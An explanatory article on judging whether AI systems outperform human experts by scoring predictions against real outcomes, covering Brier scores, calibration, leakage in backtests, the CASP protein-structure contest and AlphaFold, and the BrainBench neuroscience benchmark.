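# Testing whether AI judgment exceeds expert judgment by scoring it against outcomes

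## Scoring predictions against outcomes instead of expert opinion

Outcome-based testing compares the judgment of an AI system with that of human experts. Both predict the result of the same event or experiment, and testers record the predictions and score them against the result once it is known. Researchers have applied the method to the shapes of proteins, the findings of neuroscience studies, the prospects of new companies and the course of politics and war.

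Scoring predictions against outcomes is older than AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians or simple statistical formulas made better predictions about matters such as diagnosis and parole. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meehl insisted that both sides have the same data and that each formula be tested on new cases. Under those conditions the formulas almost always tied or won, which would not have been revealed by asking the clinicians to grade the formulas' answers.

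### Why expert grading has a ceiling

Suppose the experts in some field are right on 80 questions out of 100, and their answers are used as the answer key. A system that is right on all 100 scores only 80%, because it disagrees with the key on the 20 questions the experts got wrong, while a system that copies the experts' answers, including their mistakes, scores 100%. Even a perfect score shows only that a system matches the experts, so no score on such a test can show that it is more accurate than they are.

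Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people are poor proxies for the truth about a superhuman model's decisions. In their chess example, anyone can see who won a game, so showing that chess programs beat people doesn't require a grandmaster's opinion. Judging whether a particular move was a mistake is much harder, because the human critic understands the position less well than the program does.

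Using a second AI system to grade answers is of limited help. Trained graders can assess open-ended answers that no fixed rule could check, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that their standards still come from preferences, annotations and criteria that people supplied.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how agreement can still provide some evidence that a model outperforms humans. In an invented example, any two labellers from a large pool agree on 64% of items. Two people agree at least as often as they are both right, so if one labeller being right never makes another less likely to be right, the average labeller's accuracy is at most √0.64, or 80%. Now suppose a model matches the majority label on 85% of items. Its true accuracy is at least 85%, provided that, where the majority is wrong, the model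 is more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. Under these assumptions, the model is more accurate than the average labeller, and this can be established without knowing any of the true answers.

The proof is sound, but it does not cover the best labeller or the pooled answer. A flawless model agrees with the majority only when the majority is right, so its agreement score cannot exceed the majority's accuracy. The proof's condition also fails when a model has learned the experts' shared errors from their writings, which is when one would want a check.

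*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) defends expert judgment as irreplaceable and cites Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's conditions for trusting it: the field must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback. Where both hold, expert graders may be very good. But that feedback consists largely of outcomes, so the argument for trusting experts depends on the same evidence that an outcome test collects.

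### What people still decide

Outcome resolution means settling a question by a recorded event or measurement, under rules fixed beforehand, instead of by expert opinion. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* gives an example from an American forecasting tournament, the question of whether the Turkish government would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. An expert's estimate of how likely that was could be scored against the answer, but it had no part in deciding the answer.

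Scoring against outcomes still relies on people to choose the questions and decide how they resolved. The choice of questions can be skewed. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the betting site Polymarket leans heavily toward cryptocurrency prices and sport. People also write the resolution rules, and some events are hard to classify under them. Mellers and her co-authors observe that in 2023 analysts were still debating whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria counted as a cessation of hostilities. The final ruling can also be wrong. Polymarket has repeatedly issued mistaken or disputed rulings, and one automated procedure that Paleka and colleagues describe had an error rate of 1 to 5%. Such errors make a comparison between AI and experts less precise, but they don't necessarily favor whatever the experts believed, whereas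 expert grading inherently does.

### The Brier score and calibration

Forecasts are usually probabilities, so counting right and wrong answers isn't enough to score them. The most common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

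The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster's expected score is best when she reports her true probability. Let q be the true chance of the event and p the forecast. With chance q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; with chance 1 − q it does not, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can reduce. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and it is zero only when the forecast p equals the true probability q. Exaggerating, hedging and rounding toward a fashionable view therefore all worsen the expected score. Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, lacks this property because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

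Take an event whose true chance is 0.3. An expert's forecast is 0.5 and a model's is 0.3.

| | Score if it happens (30%) | Score if it does not (70%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model, 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The model's forecast is exactly right, yet the expert gets the better score on this question 30% of the time. Over many such questions, the model's average advantage of 0.04 becomes clear. If the same two forecasts are graded by closeness to the expert's, the model is off by 0.2 every time, and adding questions only strengthens the wrong conclusion that the model is worse.

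Brier scores from different studies may not be directly comparable. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so every two-outcome score is double the single-sided score, which counts only one of those errors. Even specialists can confuse the two. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) write out the doubled formula for a 60/40 forecast but give its possible values as 0.16 and 0.36, which are the single-sided scores. The correct values are 0.32 and 0.72.

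Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often they are right. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, but her forecast doesn't distinguish between the candidates. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners wins, which is a rate of 20% where she forecast 10%, so her calibration is worse even though her forecast is more useful. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.0085, compared with 0.0099 for the first forecaster.

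### Prospective, held-out and backtested tests

A prospective test records predictions before anyone knows the outcome. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard but concede that it can take months or years. Because the outcome does not yet exist, there is no obvious way for leakage to occur, meaning for information about the outcome to reach the predictor through training data, search results or the wording of the question. The predictor may still see other people's forecasts. Many test questions come from sites that publish a running crowd estimate, and a system that looks up and repeats that estimate will "match human forecasters" without making any judgment of its own. Paleka and colleagues would rather show the system the crowd's estimate openly and measure how much the system improves on it.

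In a held-out test, the outcome is already known, but the testers keep it from the predictor. If the result is in a laboratory's unpublished records, there is little risk of a leak. If it has been published, the article or an earlier draft may have been in the system's training data, which would compromise the test. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) asked language models and neuroscientists to tell published abstracts from versions with altered findings. Because the original abstracts were already in print, they had to check whether the models had memorised them.

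In a backtest, the testers choose a past date, try to exclude everything the predictor could have learned since then, and ask about events that have already happened. Backtests are popular because they give a score the same day, but it is hard to exclude all the later information.

Sometimes a question reveals its own answer. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A system that can detect that it is being tested on this question in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and that answer could not yet have been graded. Search engines also leak later information, even with a date filter on. When Paleka and colleagues searched for Wuhan and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Instructing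 a model to disregard what it learned later does not solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that language models cannot reliably identify which parts of their knowledge postdate the cutoff date.

Leakage through the training data is the hardest kind to prevent. A model's developer may state a cutoff date for its training data, but the date is approximate. If the cutoff falls after the date from which the model is supposed to be forecasting, the model may have read about the outcome. The usual check is whether the model does better on questions that resolved before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can signal leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no answer could have been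 in the training data, and four of the five still did better on the earlier questions. This can happen without leakage because a model knows more about the months close to its cutoff than about later ones.

Even partial leakage can make a model look much more accurate than it is. In Zhang and Stadie's working model, leaked information moves a forecast some fraction of the way toward the true outcome. If it moves the forecast halfway, the error halves and the squared error falls to a quarter, so half of the leaked signal yields 75% of the improvement that full memorisation would bring. Zhang and Stadie do not conclude that backtests are useless, since a comparison model known to be free of the leak, or a sudden jump in error exactly at a known cutoff, can show how much leakage there was. Without such a reference, a backtest is weak evidence that a model has beaten experts. The experts' forecasts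 must also have been made at the time, because people remember what happened.

### Which humans the system has to beat

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that "superhuman" can mean better than the average person, the average expert, any single human, or humanity's collective ability. In forecasting, the usual high standard is the superforecaster, a person selected for unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

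The term "superforecaster" comes from a series of contests that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to forecast geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year with thousands of volunteers who made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. At the end of each year, the project moved its most accurate 2% into elite teams. If their success had been luck, their accuracy should have fallen back toward the average the next year, but it did not. This is good evidence of skill, though working together may also have helped them. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes them as partly discovered and partly created.

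People who know a subject well are not necessarily strong forecasters of it. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cites a case in which experienced amateur forecasters on Metaculus appear to have outperformed infectious-disease modellers on several questions about the pandemic.

How the testers combine the experts' forecasts matters as much as which experts they recruit. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.3 and three experts answer 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. A system that answers 0.4 is closer to the truth than two of the three, and its expected Brier score is well below their average. But it loses to their median, which is 0.3, because the errors on either side cancel. Members of a team that deliberates can also share facts that only one of them knew, which taking a median does not allow. In the Good Judgment Project, people who worked in online teams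 of roughly 10 to 15 were more accurate than people who forecast alone in each of four years. Beating one expert, beating the median of a group and beating a deliberating team are three separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

Whether a model exceeds human judgment can depend on which humans it is compared with. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters for a benchmark of questions about future events. On questions drawn from statistical databases, the public's median forecast scored 0.153 and the superforecasters' scored 0.118 (lower is better). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, scored 0.138, better than the public but worse than the superforecasters.

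### What a claim of above-expert judgment needs

- Predictions fixed in advance, together with the rules for resolving the questions. Otherwise a tester can drop awkward questions, or settle ambiguous ones, after seeing who would gain.
- The same questions for both sides. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate expects a Brier score of 0.25 on even-chance events and 0.0475 on events that happen one time in twenty, so an easier set of questions can pass for better judgment.
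- Comparable information, as Meehl required. Karger and colleagues give people and models a common due date, though they release the questions to model developers only 24 hours ahead and allow ten days for the human survey.
- A strong human baseline, with enough people behind each number. The superforecaster median in *ForecastBench* rested on an average of eight forecasts per question, and on some questions only three.
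- Enough outcomes, and outcomes that do not all hang on one event. *Compromising improves forecasting* retells how Croesus, king of Lydia in the sixth century BC, tested seven oracles by asking what he would be doing on a certain day, and chose Delphi for answering that he would be making a lamb-and-tortoise stew. That reply was specific enough to impress. Had he asked a yes-or-no question, three or four of the seven could have passed by guessing. A hundred questions are not much safer if most of them turn on who wins an election: a forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain then has an even chance, in a close race, of looking brilliant on nearly all of them.

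## Protein structures predicted before the experiment is published: CASP and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The order of the amino acids is called its sequence, and the arrangement of its atoms once folded is called its structure. Measuring a structure can take months or years of laboratory work. Scientific American dates the first attempts to predict structures by calculation to the 1970s. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested such predictions every two years against structures that nobody has yet published. CASP probably provides the clearest case of an AI system overtaking specialists on a question that a measurement can settle.

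### How CASP works

The schedule that CASP (2026) published for its seventeenth round, CASP17, together with CASP's call for targets, sets out these steps:

1. Laboratories offer structures, known as targets, that they have solved or expect to solve within months. They agree to keep the data out of papers, preprints, conference material and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, until the predictors have finished.
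2. The organisers publish the sequence of each target. In 2026 they scheduled the releases from late April to the end of July.
3. Research groups submit models of the structure by a deadline. Servers, which are programs that answer without human help, typically have about three days.
4. The laboratories hand over the measured positions of the atoms, in 2026 by 1 September.
5. Independent assessors compare the models with the experimental structures. They may not compete in the part of the contest they judge, and where possible they reuse the criteria of earlier rounds. The organisers release the results just before a conference at the end of the year.

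Predictors have not seen the structures, and the assessors also evaluate the entries blindly, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*. CASP is a held-out test when a laboratory has already solved its target and a prospective test when the laboratory is still working on it. The risk of leakage is low in both cases. A model's training data can include the structures of related proteins, and predictors routinely use such structures as templates. This is legitimate, but it makes some targets far easier than others.

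The usual score for a single protein is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". The assessor lays the model over the experimental structure and finds the percentage of residues (the amino acids in the chain) that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, somewhat less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. As *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula, the score is the mean of the four percentages:

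GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

If 70% of the residues are within 1 Å, 85% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and 100% within 8 Å, the score is 350/4, or 87.5.

A model with every residue 0.9 Å out of place still scores 100. But if a model gets both rigid halves of a protein exactly right and joins them at the wrong angle, its score may drop to about 50, because only one half can be laid over the experimental structure at a time. Assessors therefore score some proteins in separate pieces. In CASP16, the 2024 round, 42 of the 54 scored units were whole proteins. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the assessors judged nearly all the joints in the divided proteins to be flexible. Dividing those proteins seems reasonable, but it is a human decision that affects the score.

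### AlphaFold 2 and the expert groups

In 2018, CASP entrants predicted the overall fold of most proteins correctly for the first time. Two years later, at CASP14, Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on known sequences and structures. DeepMind announced a median GDT_TS of 92.4. John Jumper and colleagues, who built the system, reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group, with the worst-fitting 5% of residues excluded. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, called the result "just astonishing" in The Scientist's article *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*.

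The rival groups were modelling specialists who had their own software and could correct its output by hand, so AlphaFold 2 beat expert judgment combined with the experts' best tools. That is a harder standard than unaided judgment. Because the two were combined, we can't tell from CASP14 how much of the margin came from better software and how much from the experts' own decisions.

CASP records results for servers and expert groups separately, which gives a better idea of what human intervention adds. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that methods with human input beat servers for much of CASP's history. In CASP16, however, the highest-scoring entrant on single proteins was a server, Yang-Server, which combined AlphaFold with a thorough search for related sequences. People designed that search, but no one adjusted the server's individual predictions.

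AlphaFold also estimates how accurate its models are, which matters to a biologist who has no experimental structure to check them against. In CASP16, a team called MassiveFold tested such estimates by supplying about 8,040 models for each target and asking groups to pick the best. The evaluation used LDDT, which measures local agreement with the experimental structure on a scale from 0 to 1. On 24 single-protein targets where the models differed substantially, choosing by AlphaFold 2's confidence typically gave a model that scored about 0.02 below the best available, compared with about 0.05 for the best methods from other groups.

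### What CASP15 and CASP16 left unsolved

Predicting the structure of single proteins is close to a solved problem. The median GDT_TS of the best model submitted for each target was already above 90 in 2020, rose slightly in 2022 and hardly changed in 2024. Users can expect somewhat lower accuracy, because nobody knows in advance which group will be best on a given protein. Still, the preprint of *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors missed no folds. Size seems to be the main remaining difficulty. In 21 of the scored units, even the best model fell below 90, and only three of those units came from targets with fewer than 500 residues.

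Many proteins work in complexes, where two or more chains bind together. Assessors score predicted complexes partly on the contacts between chains, using a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises missing and false contacts. Predictions improved enormously at CASP15 in 2022, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute directly to AlphaFold methods. In CASP16 the median of the best scores was about 0.8. They think the experimental limit is probably higher, so predictions of complexes still have more room to improve than those of single proteins. Some of the gain since 2022 may also have come from easier targets.

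In CASP16, groups also had to work out how many copies of each chain a complex contains. Earlier rounds had supplied this number, which a biologist studying a new complex may not know. Many groups got it right for about 70% of targets, usually by looking at related complexes. For the rest, they had to build models with several different numbers of copies and compare the results.

Complexes of antibodies with the molecules they recognise are much harder to predict. Proteins that evolved together tend to have matching changes, which help a predictor find where they touch, but an antibody and the molecule it recognises lack that shared history. The best group in CASP16 on these targets, kozakovvajda, exceeded a 60% success rate. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* emphasises that AlphaFold was not the group's main modelling framework, although the group combined a physics-based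 method for fitting molecules together with extensive sampling from AlphaFold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues are more cautious about crediting the physics, and they count poor scores on three of the eight targets. With only eight targets, one success or failure changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points.

Expert groups may still have an advantage in predicting difficult interactions. The eighth evaluation of CAPRI, CASP's sister contest for interactions between proteins, had 11 targets, most of them difficult. *Protein-protein interaction prediction in the pre- and post-AlphaFold era* finds that AlphaFold did well on these targets in retrospect, but human predictors still outperformed AI on the difficult ones, particularly those involving antibodies and nucleic acids.

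Newer software may have narrowed that gap. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports success rates of 67% to 76% for three recent models on 172 antibody interfaces, compared with 47.9% for AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version. Tamarind has a commercial interest because it runs such models as a business, though it says it was sceptical at first. A more serious problem is that its benchmark lacks CASP's secrecy, so leakage may have raised these percentages.

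The methods that worked for proteins have so far not worked for RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. CASP16 had 42 RNA targets, and almost every prediction was poor when no related structure was available as a template. Deep learning did no better than older approaches. Predictions usually reproduced the standard pairings that hold RNA's double helices together, but not the unusual ones that help determine the rest of the shape. For one typical target, the closest prediction had none of the six unusual pairs found in the experiment and included one that wasn't there. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely cause is a shortage of training examples, since the Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

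AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran as a control, comfortably beat every participating group at placing ligands, small molecules such as drugs that bind to a protein. Its median error was just over 1 Å, well within the field's usual threshold of 2.5 Å. But Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that a chemist deciding which compound to make next would accept an error above about 1 Å, and roughly half the predictions exceeded that. The targets were also fairly easy. The companies Roche and Idorsia supplied 228 complexes of well-studied drug targets, 189 of them involving the same protein, autotaxin. Predictions of how tightly the ligands bind were poor, and they did not improve when the organisers gave participants the experimental structures.

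More data might help with ligands. Inc. Russia describes a project in which pharmaceutical companies trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 confidential structures. The share of highly accurate predictions on 1,056 test structures rose from about a third to more than half. Nobody outside the project can freely test the model yet, and the work has not been peer-reviewed.

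Many proteins switch between several shapes, and predicting these alternative conformations is a different problem. The CASP16 assessors counted five partial successes among ten such targets. For only one of the five, a group accurately predicted a shape that experiments had not already revealed, and even in that case the public archive contained distantly related proteins in that shape.

### CASP17 and its funding

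The organisers of CASP17 concentrated on these weaknesses. CASP's mid-season count lists 35 RNA targets, more than the 31 protein targets released at the first stage, and 269 registered groups, made up of 195 expert groups and 74 servers. In the call for targets, the organisers told laboratories that a structure was probably too easy for the contest if AlphaFold 3 could model it well. This makes sense if the aim is to improve the methods, but it complicates the comparison with human experts because it puts AlphaFold 3 at a disadvantage. It also means that a lower average score than in 2024 would not show that prediction had become worse.

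The first results came out with the conference in Rome. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, covers a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their models. It came first for single proteins, the number of subunits, immune complexes and protein complexes overall. The news came from the supercomputer centre itself, and the article gives rankings without scores. The first place for immune complexes could therefore mean that the problem is nearly solved, or only that the other teams' predictions were worse.

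CASP's long-standing public grant came up for renewal between the two rounds. *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a record from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), shows an award of $638,990 for fiscal 2024 and a project period that ended on 31 May 2025. CASP17 went ahead the next year, and its website still lists the NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences as sponsor. The listing does not show whether a new grant replaced the old one, so CASP's funding since mid-2025 is uncertain.

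### Errors in the experimental structures

CASP treats the laboratory's structure as the right answer, but that structure is partly an interpretation. X-ray crystallography and cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, both produce a map of density. People then use software to fit atoms into the map, and they can make mistakes. In CASP16, the assessor for cryo-electron microscopy compared how well the experimental structures and the predicted models fitted the maps, and suggested possible improvements to three of the experimental structures. An answer key made of expert opinion could not have been corrected this way, because it would have had no underlying data to check.

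Even an unbiased experiment has errors that limit what the test can detect. If a model's positions are off from the truth by a root-mean-square distance m, the experiment's are off by e, and the two errors are independent, then the root-mean-square distance between model and experiment is √(m² + e²). With an experimental error of 0.5 Å, a perfect model appears to be off by 0.5 Å, a model with a true error of 0.3 Å by 0.58 Å, and one with a true error of 0.6 Å by 0.78 Å. The 0.6 Å error is twice the 0.3 Å error but appears only about a third larger. As predictions improve, experimental error obscures more of the difference between them.

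Kryshtafovych and colleagues believe that predictions for most single proteins have reached this limit, which would explain why the scores stopped rising. They may be right, since AlphaFold 3 brought almost no further gain in the top scores and recent progress has come mostly from fewer bad models. But the large majority of CASP16 methods incorporated some version of AlphaFold, so they could also have stalled together because they share a weakness, and the plateau alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

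A direct way to estimate the best score a prediction could achieve is to measure the same thing twice and see how well the measurements agree. CASP16 did this for the water and ions around a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up chemical reactions, using two independent cryo-electron microscopy studies. All 18 submissions came from simulations or similar methods, and they agreed with experiment considerably less well than the two studies agreed with each other. Disagreement between the experiments therefore could not explain all of the predictions' error.

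The experimental method can also affect the score. Predictions agree less well with structures from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) than with those from other methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say the reasons are not fully understood. The NMR structures might be less accurate. Alternatively, since NMR is usually done on proteins in solution, a protein in solution might differ from the same protein in a crystal, in which case both experiments could be right.

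Sometimes the experiment is correct but incomplete. Laboratories had observed two shapes of one piece of RNA from HIV, and the closest submitted model lay between them. The two known structures aren't enough to determine whether the model is wrong or shows a shape that the molecule passes through and that no experiment has yet observed.

Crystallographers also use predictions to help determine structures experimentally. Their detectors record how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays but not the phase of the waves, which is needed to calculate the density map. They often take approximate phases from a similar structure. *AlphaFold two years on* cites cases in which an AlphaFold prediction supplied usable phases after every candidate from the Protein Data Bank had failed. These successes are good evidence for AlphaFold, since a badly wrong shape would generally not have led to a solution. *Accelerating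 crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a tool that alternates between predicting the structure and rebuilding it against the data.

If a laboratory starts from AlphaFold's model, some of the model's mistakes may survive where the data are weak. Scoring AlphaFold against the finished structure would then count these shared mistakes as correct answers. The errors m and e in the calculation above would no longer be independent, and the prediction would look more accurate than it is.

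Comparing predictions with the density maps reduces this problem, provided the maps do not depend on the predictions. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison using crystallographic data. Many predictions matched the maps closely, but some high-confidence ones did not. Terwilliger and colleagues conclude that the predictions speed up experimental work without replacing it. This fits with the CASP results, because a method can be better than every rival predictor and still be wrong about a detail that a biologist needs.

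### Why protein structure suits an outcome test

Each CASP target yields hundreds of measured positions, so a single protein can show in detail where a prediction succeeds and where it fails, whereas a yes-or-no forecast gives one bit of information. But the positions are not independent trials, because a model with the wrong fold will have most of its residues wrong together. The number of unrelated proteins therefore matters more than the number of residues for comparing two predictors.

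The wait is also short. In CASP17 it was about seven months, from the first sequences in late April to the results due at the end of November. Laboratories were going to measure these structures anyway, so CASP doesn't have to pay for the experiments. But it can only use structures that laboratories choose to study and manage to solve, which leaves out molecules that never yield a clear structure.

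Finally, the task is always to predict the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence, so developers can train a system for that task on the more than 200,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank. The resulting skill is specialised. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins but were still clearly weak at predicting a complete structure. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* gives average TM-scores of 0.38 for OpenAI's internal model and 0.93 for ESMFold2, a system built for proteins. The TM-score runs from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 indicates the right fold.

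Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, tested general-purpose AI agents that write and run their own code. The agents predicted protein structures reasonably well when they had access to databases of sequences and structures. Without the databases, their accuracy fell sharply, and they were barely better than chance at choosing the best of several attempts at a protein.

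## Neuroscience results: BrainBench

In BrainBench, a test that Luo and colleagues published in November 2024, language models and neuroscientists chose between two versions of a journal article's abstract, the real one and one with the findings changed. This format gives assessors a way to score predictions of findings that are usually reported in words, such as that a drug impairs a certain kind of memory. They can't compare those predictions with a measured structure, as they do in CASP. Language models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time and neuroscientists 63.4%.

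Luo and colleagues call BrainBench a forward-looking benchmark because it asks for the results of studies that are new to the test-taker. The results are new only to the test-taker, since the journal had already published all of them. Most tests of scientific knowledge are backward-looking and ask about facts the field has already accepted. Language models tend to blend information from many sources, which causes errors when they summarise an existing paper, but Luo and colleagues argue that this tendency is useful for predicting the result of a new experiment.

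### How the test works

The abstracts come from articles that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023, in five subfields ranging from molecules and cells to behaviour. Neuroscientists among the co-authors created 200 altered versions, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, created another 100. Both had to leave the background and methods unchanged and make the smallest edits that would change the main result, such as swapping the roles of two brain regions or replacing "decreases" with "increases". They also had to change any later sentence that depended on the result. The headline figures are for the 200 human-made pairs.

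Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and a newsletter. They excluded 31 who failed simple attention checks, never rated their confidence or expertise, or admitted cheating. The remaining 171 had ten years of research experience on average, and most were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff. Each participant judged nine pairs, six of them human-made. Luo and colleagues discarded answers from people who recognised the study or took less than five seconds, which left 1,011 answers on the human-made pairs, about five per pair.

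The models did not have to state which abstract was real. The testers gave each model the two abstracts separately and counted the one with the lower perplexity as its choice. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a probability based on the ones before it. For a text of t tokens,

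PPL = exp{ −(1/t) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) },

which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose a short finding has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. If an altered version ends in a token with a probability of 1/64 instead of 1/8, the product is 1/512 and the perplexity is 8. The testers would record the first version as the model's choice and treat the gap between 4 and 8 as a measure of its confidence.

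### Models against experts

The main study tested 15 models from four families (Llama 2, Galactica, Falcon and Mistral), first released between November 2022 and September 2023. All 15 beat the experts' average in every subfield. Human accuracy rose to only 66.2% when Luo and colleagues kept just the fifth of answers for which the experts rated their expertise highest. Because guessing gives 50%, the raw scores understate the difference between models and experts. If a test-taker either knows the answer or tosses a coin, the models' 81.4% corresponds to knowing 63% of the answers, and the experts' 63.4% to knowing 27%.

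The gap is too large to be explained by chance in which abstracts were chosen. With 200 pairs, the standard error of one model's score is just under 3 percentage points, and the gap is 18. But the human baseline is the average score of people working alone without looking anything up, whereas the expert groups in CASP had their own software and days or weeks to use it. Experts would also score higher if they pooled their answers. If five people of this accuracy voted independently on equally difficult pairs, their majority would be right 74% of the time, and a majority of eleven would be right 82% of the time, about as often as the models. Real experts share some misconceptions, so a real panel would probably gain less. BrainBench shows that models beat a typical neuroscientist's unaided judgment, but not whether they would beat a panel's.

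Both the models and the experts were right more often when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues call this calibration, but it is weaker than calibration in forecasting because a perplexity gap is not a probability.

The experts and the models mostly found different pairs hard. Luo and colleagues ranked the pairs by the experts' accuracy and by each model's perplexity gap. The rank correlation averaged 0.15 between a model and the experts, and 0.75 between two models. The models therefore seem to rely on something they share with each other but not with people. This could be knowledge scattered across more papers than anyone can read, or a feature of the text that people don't notice. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because each pair had only five expert answers. The experts' accuracy on a pair therefore has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, and this noise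 pulls the correlation between experts and models toward zero.

If models and experts make different mistakes, combining their judgments should help. Luo and colleagues report that on BrainBench the combination outperformed either alone, based on *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which used only the 100 pairs made by GPT-4. The models' lead over the experts was smaller on those pairs than on the human-made ones. Because a large lead can leave experts with nothing to add, the result may not carry over to the human-made pairs.

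### BrainGPT

Luo and colleagues made BrainGPT by further training Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on neuroscience text. They used low-rank adaptation, which left the original parameters fixed and trained an added set about 8% as large. The training text came from 332,807 abstracts and 123,085 full articles published between 2002 and 2022.

Accuracy on BrainBench rose by 3%, or about six pairs out of 200. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* gives the new accuracy as 86%. Luo and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their test compares the model's perplexity on the real abstracts before and after the extra training. Perplexity fell, but it could have fallen just as much on the altered abstracts. The test therefore shows that BrainGPT adapted to neuroscience writing, but there is much weaker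 evidence that it got better at choosing the real abstract.

### Checks for shortcuts and memorisation

A model might detect that an altered sentence sounds odd without using anything about the study's design. To test this, Luo and colleagues removed the rest of the abstract and scored the models on the altered sentences alone. Accuracy dropped sharply. When they mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, the models did better than with no context but worse than with the real one. So the models benefit somewhat from general neuroscience text and more from the details of the particular study.

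Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the abstracts. They compared each text's perplexity with how far zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. If zlib compresses a text poorly but a model assigns it a high probability (low perplexity), the text probably appeared many times in the model's training data. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, papers known to be in Galactica's training data did not show it either. Luo and colleagues infer that when a paper appears only once in training, models absorb it as part of a general pattern. They may be right, but the Galactica result also means that this check cannot detect whether a model was trained on a particular abstract.

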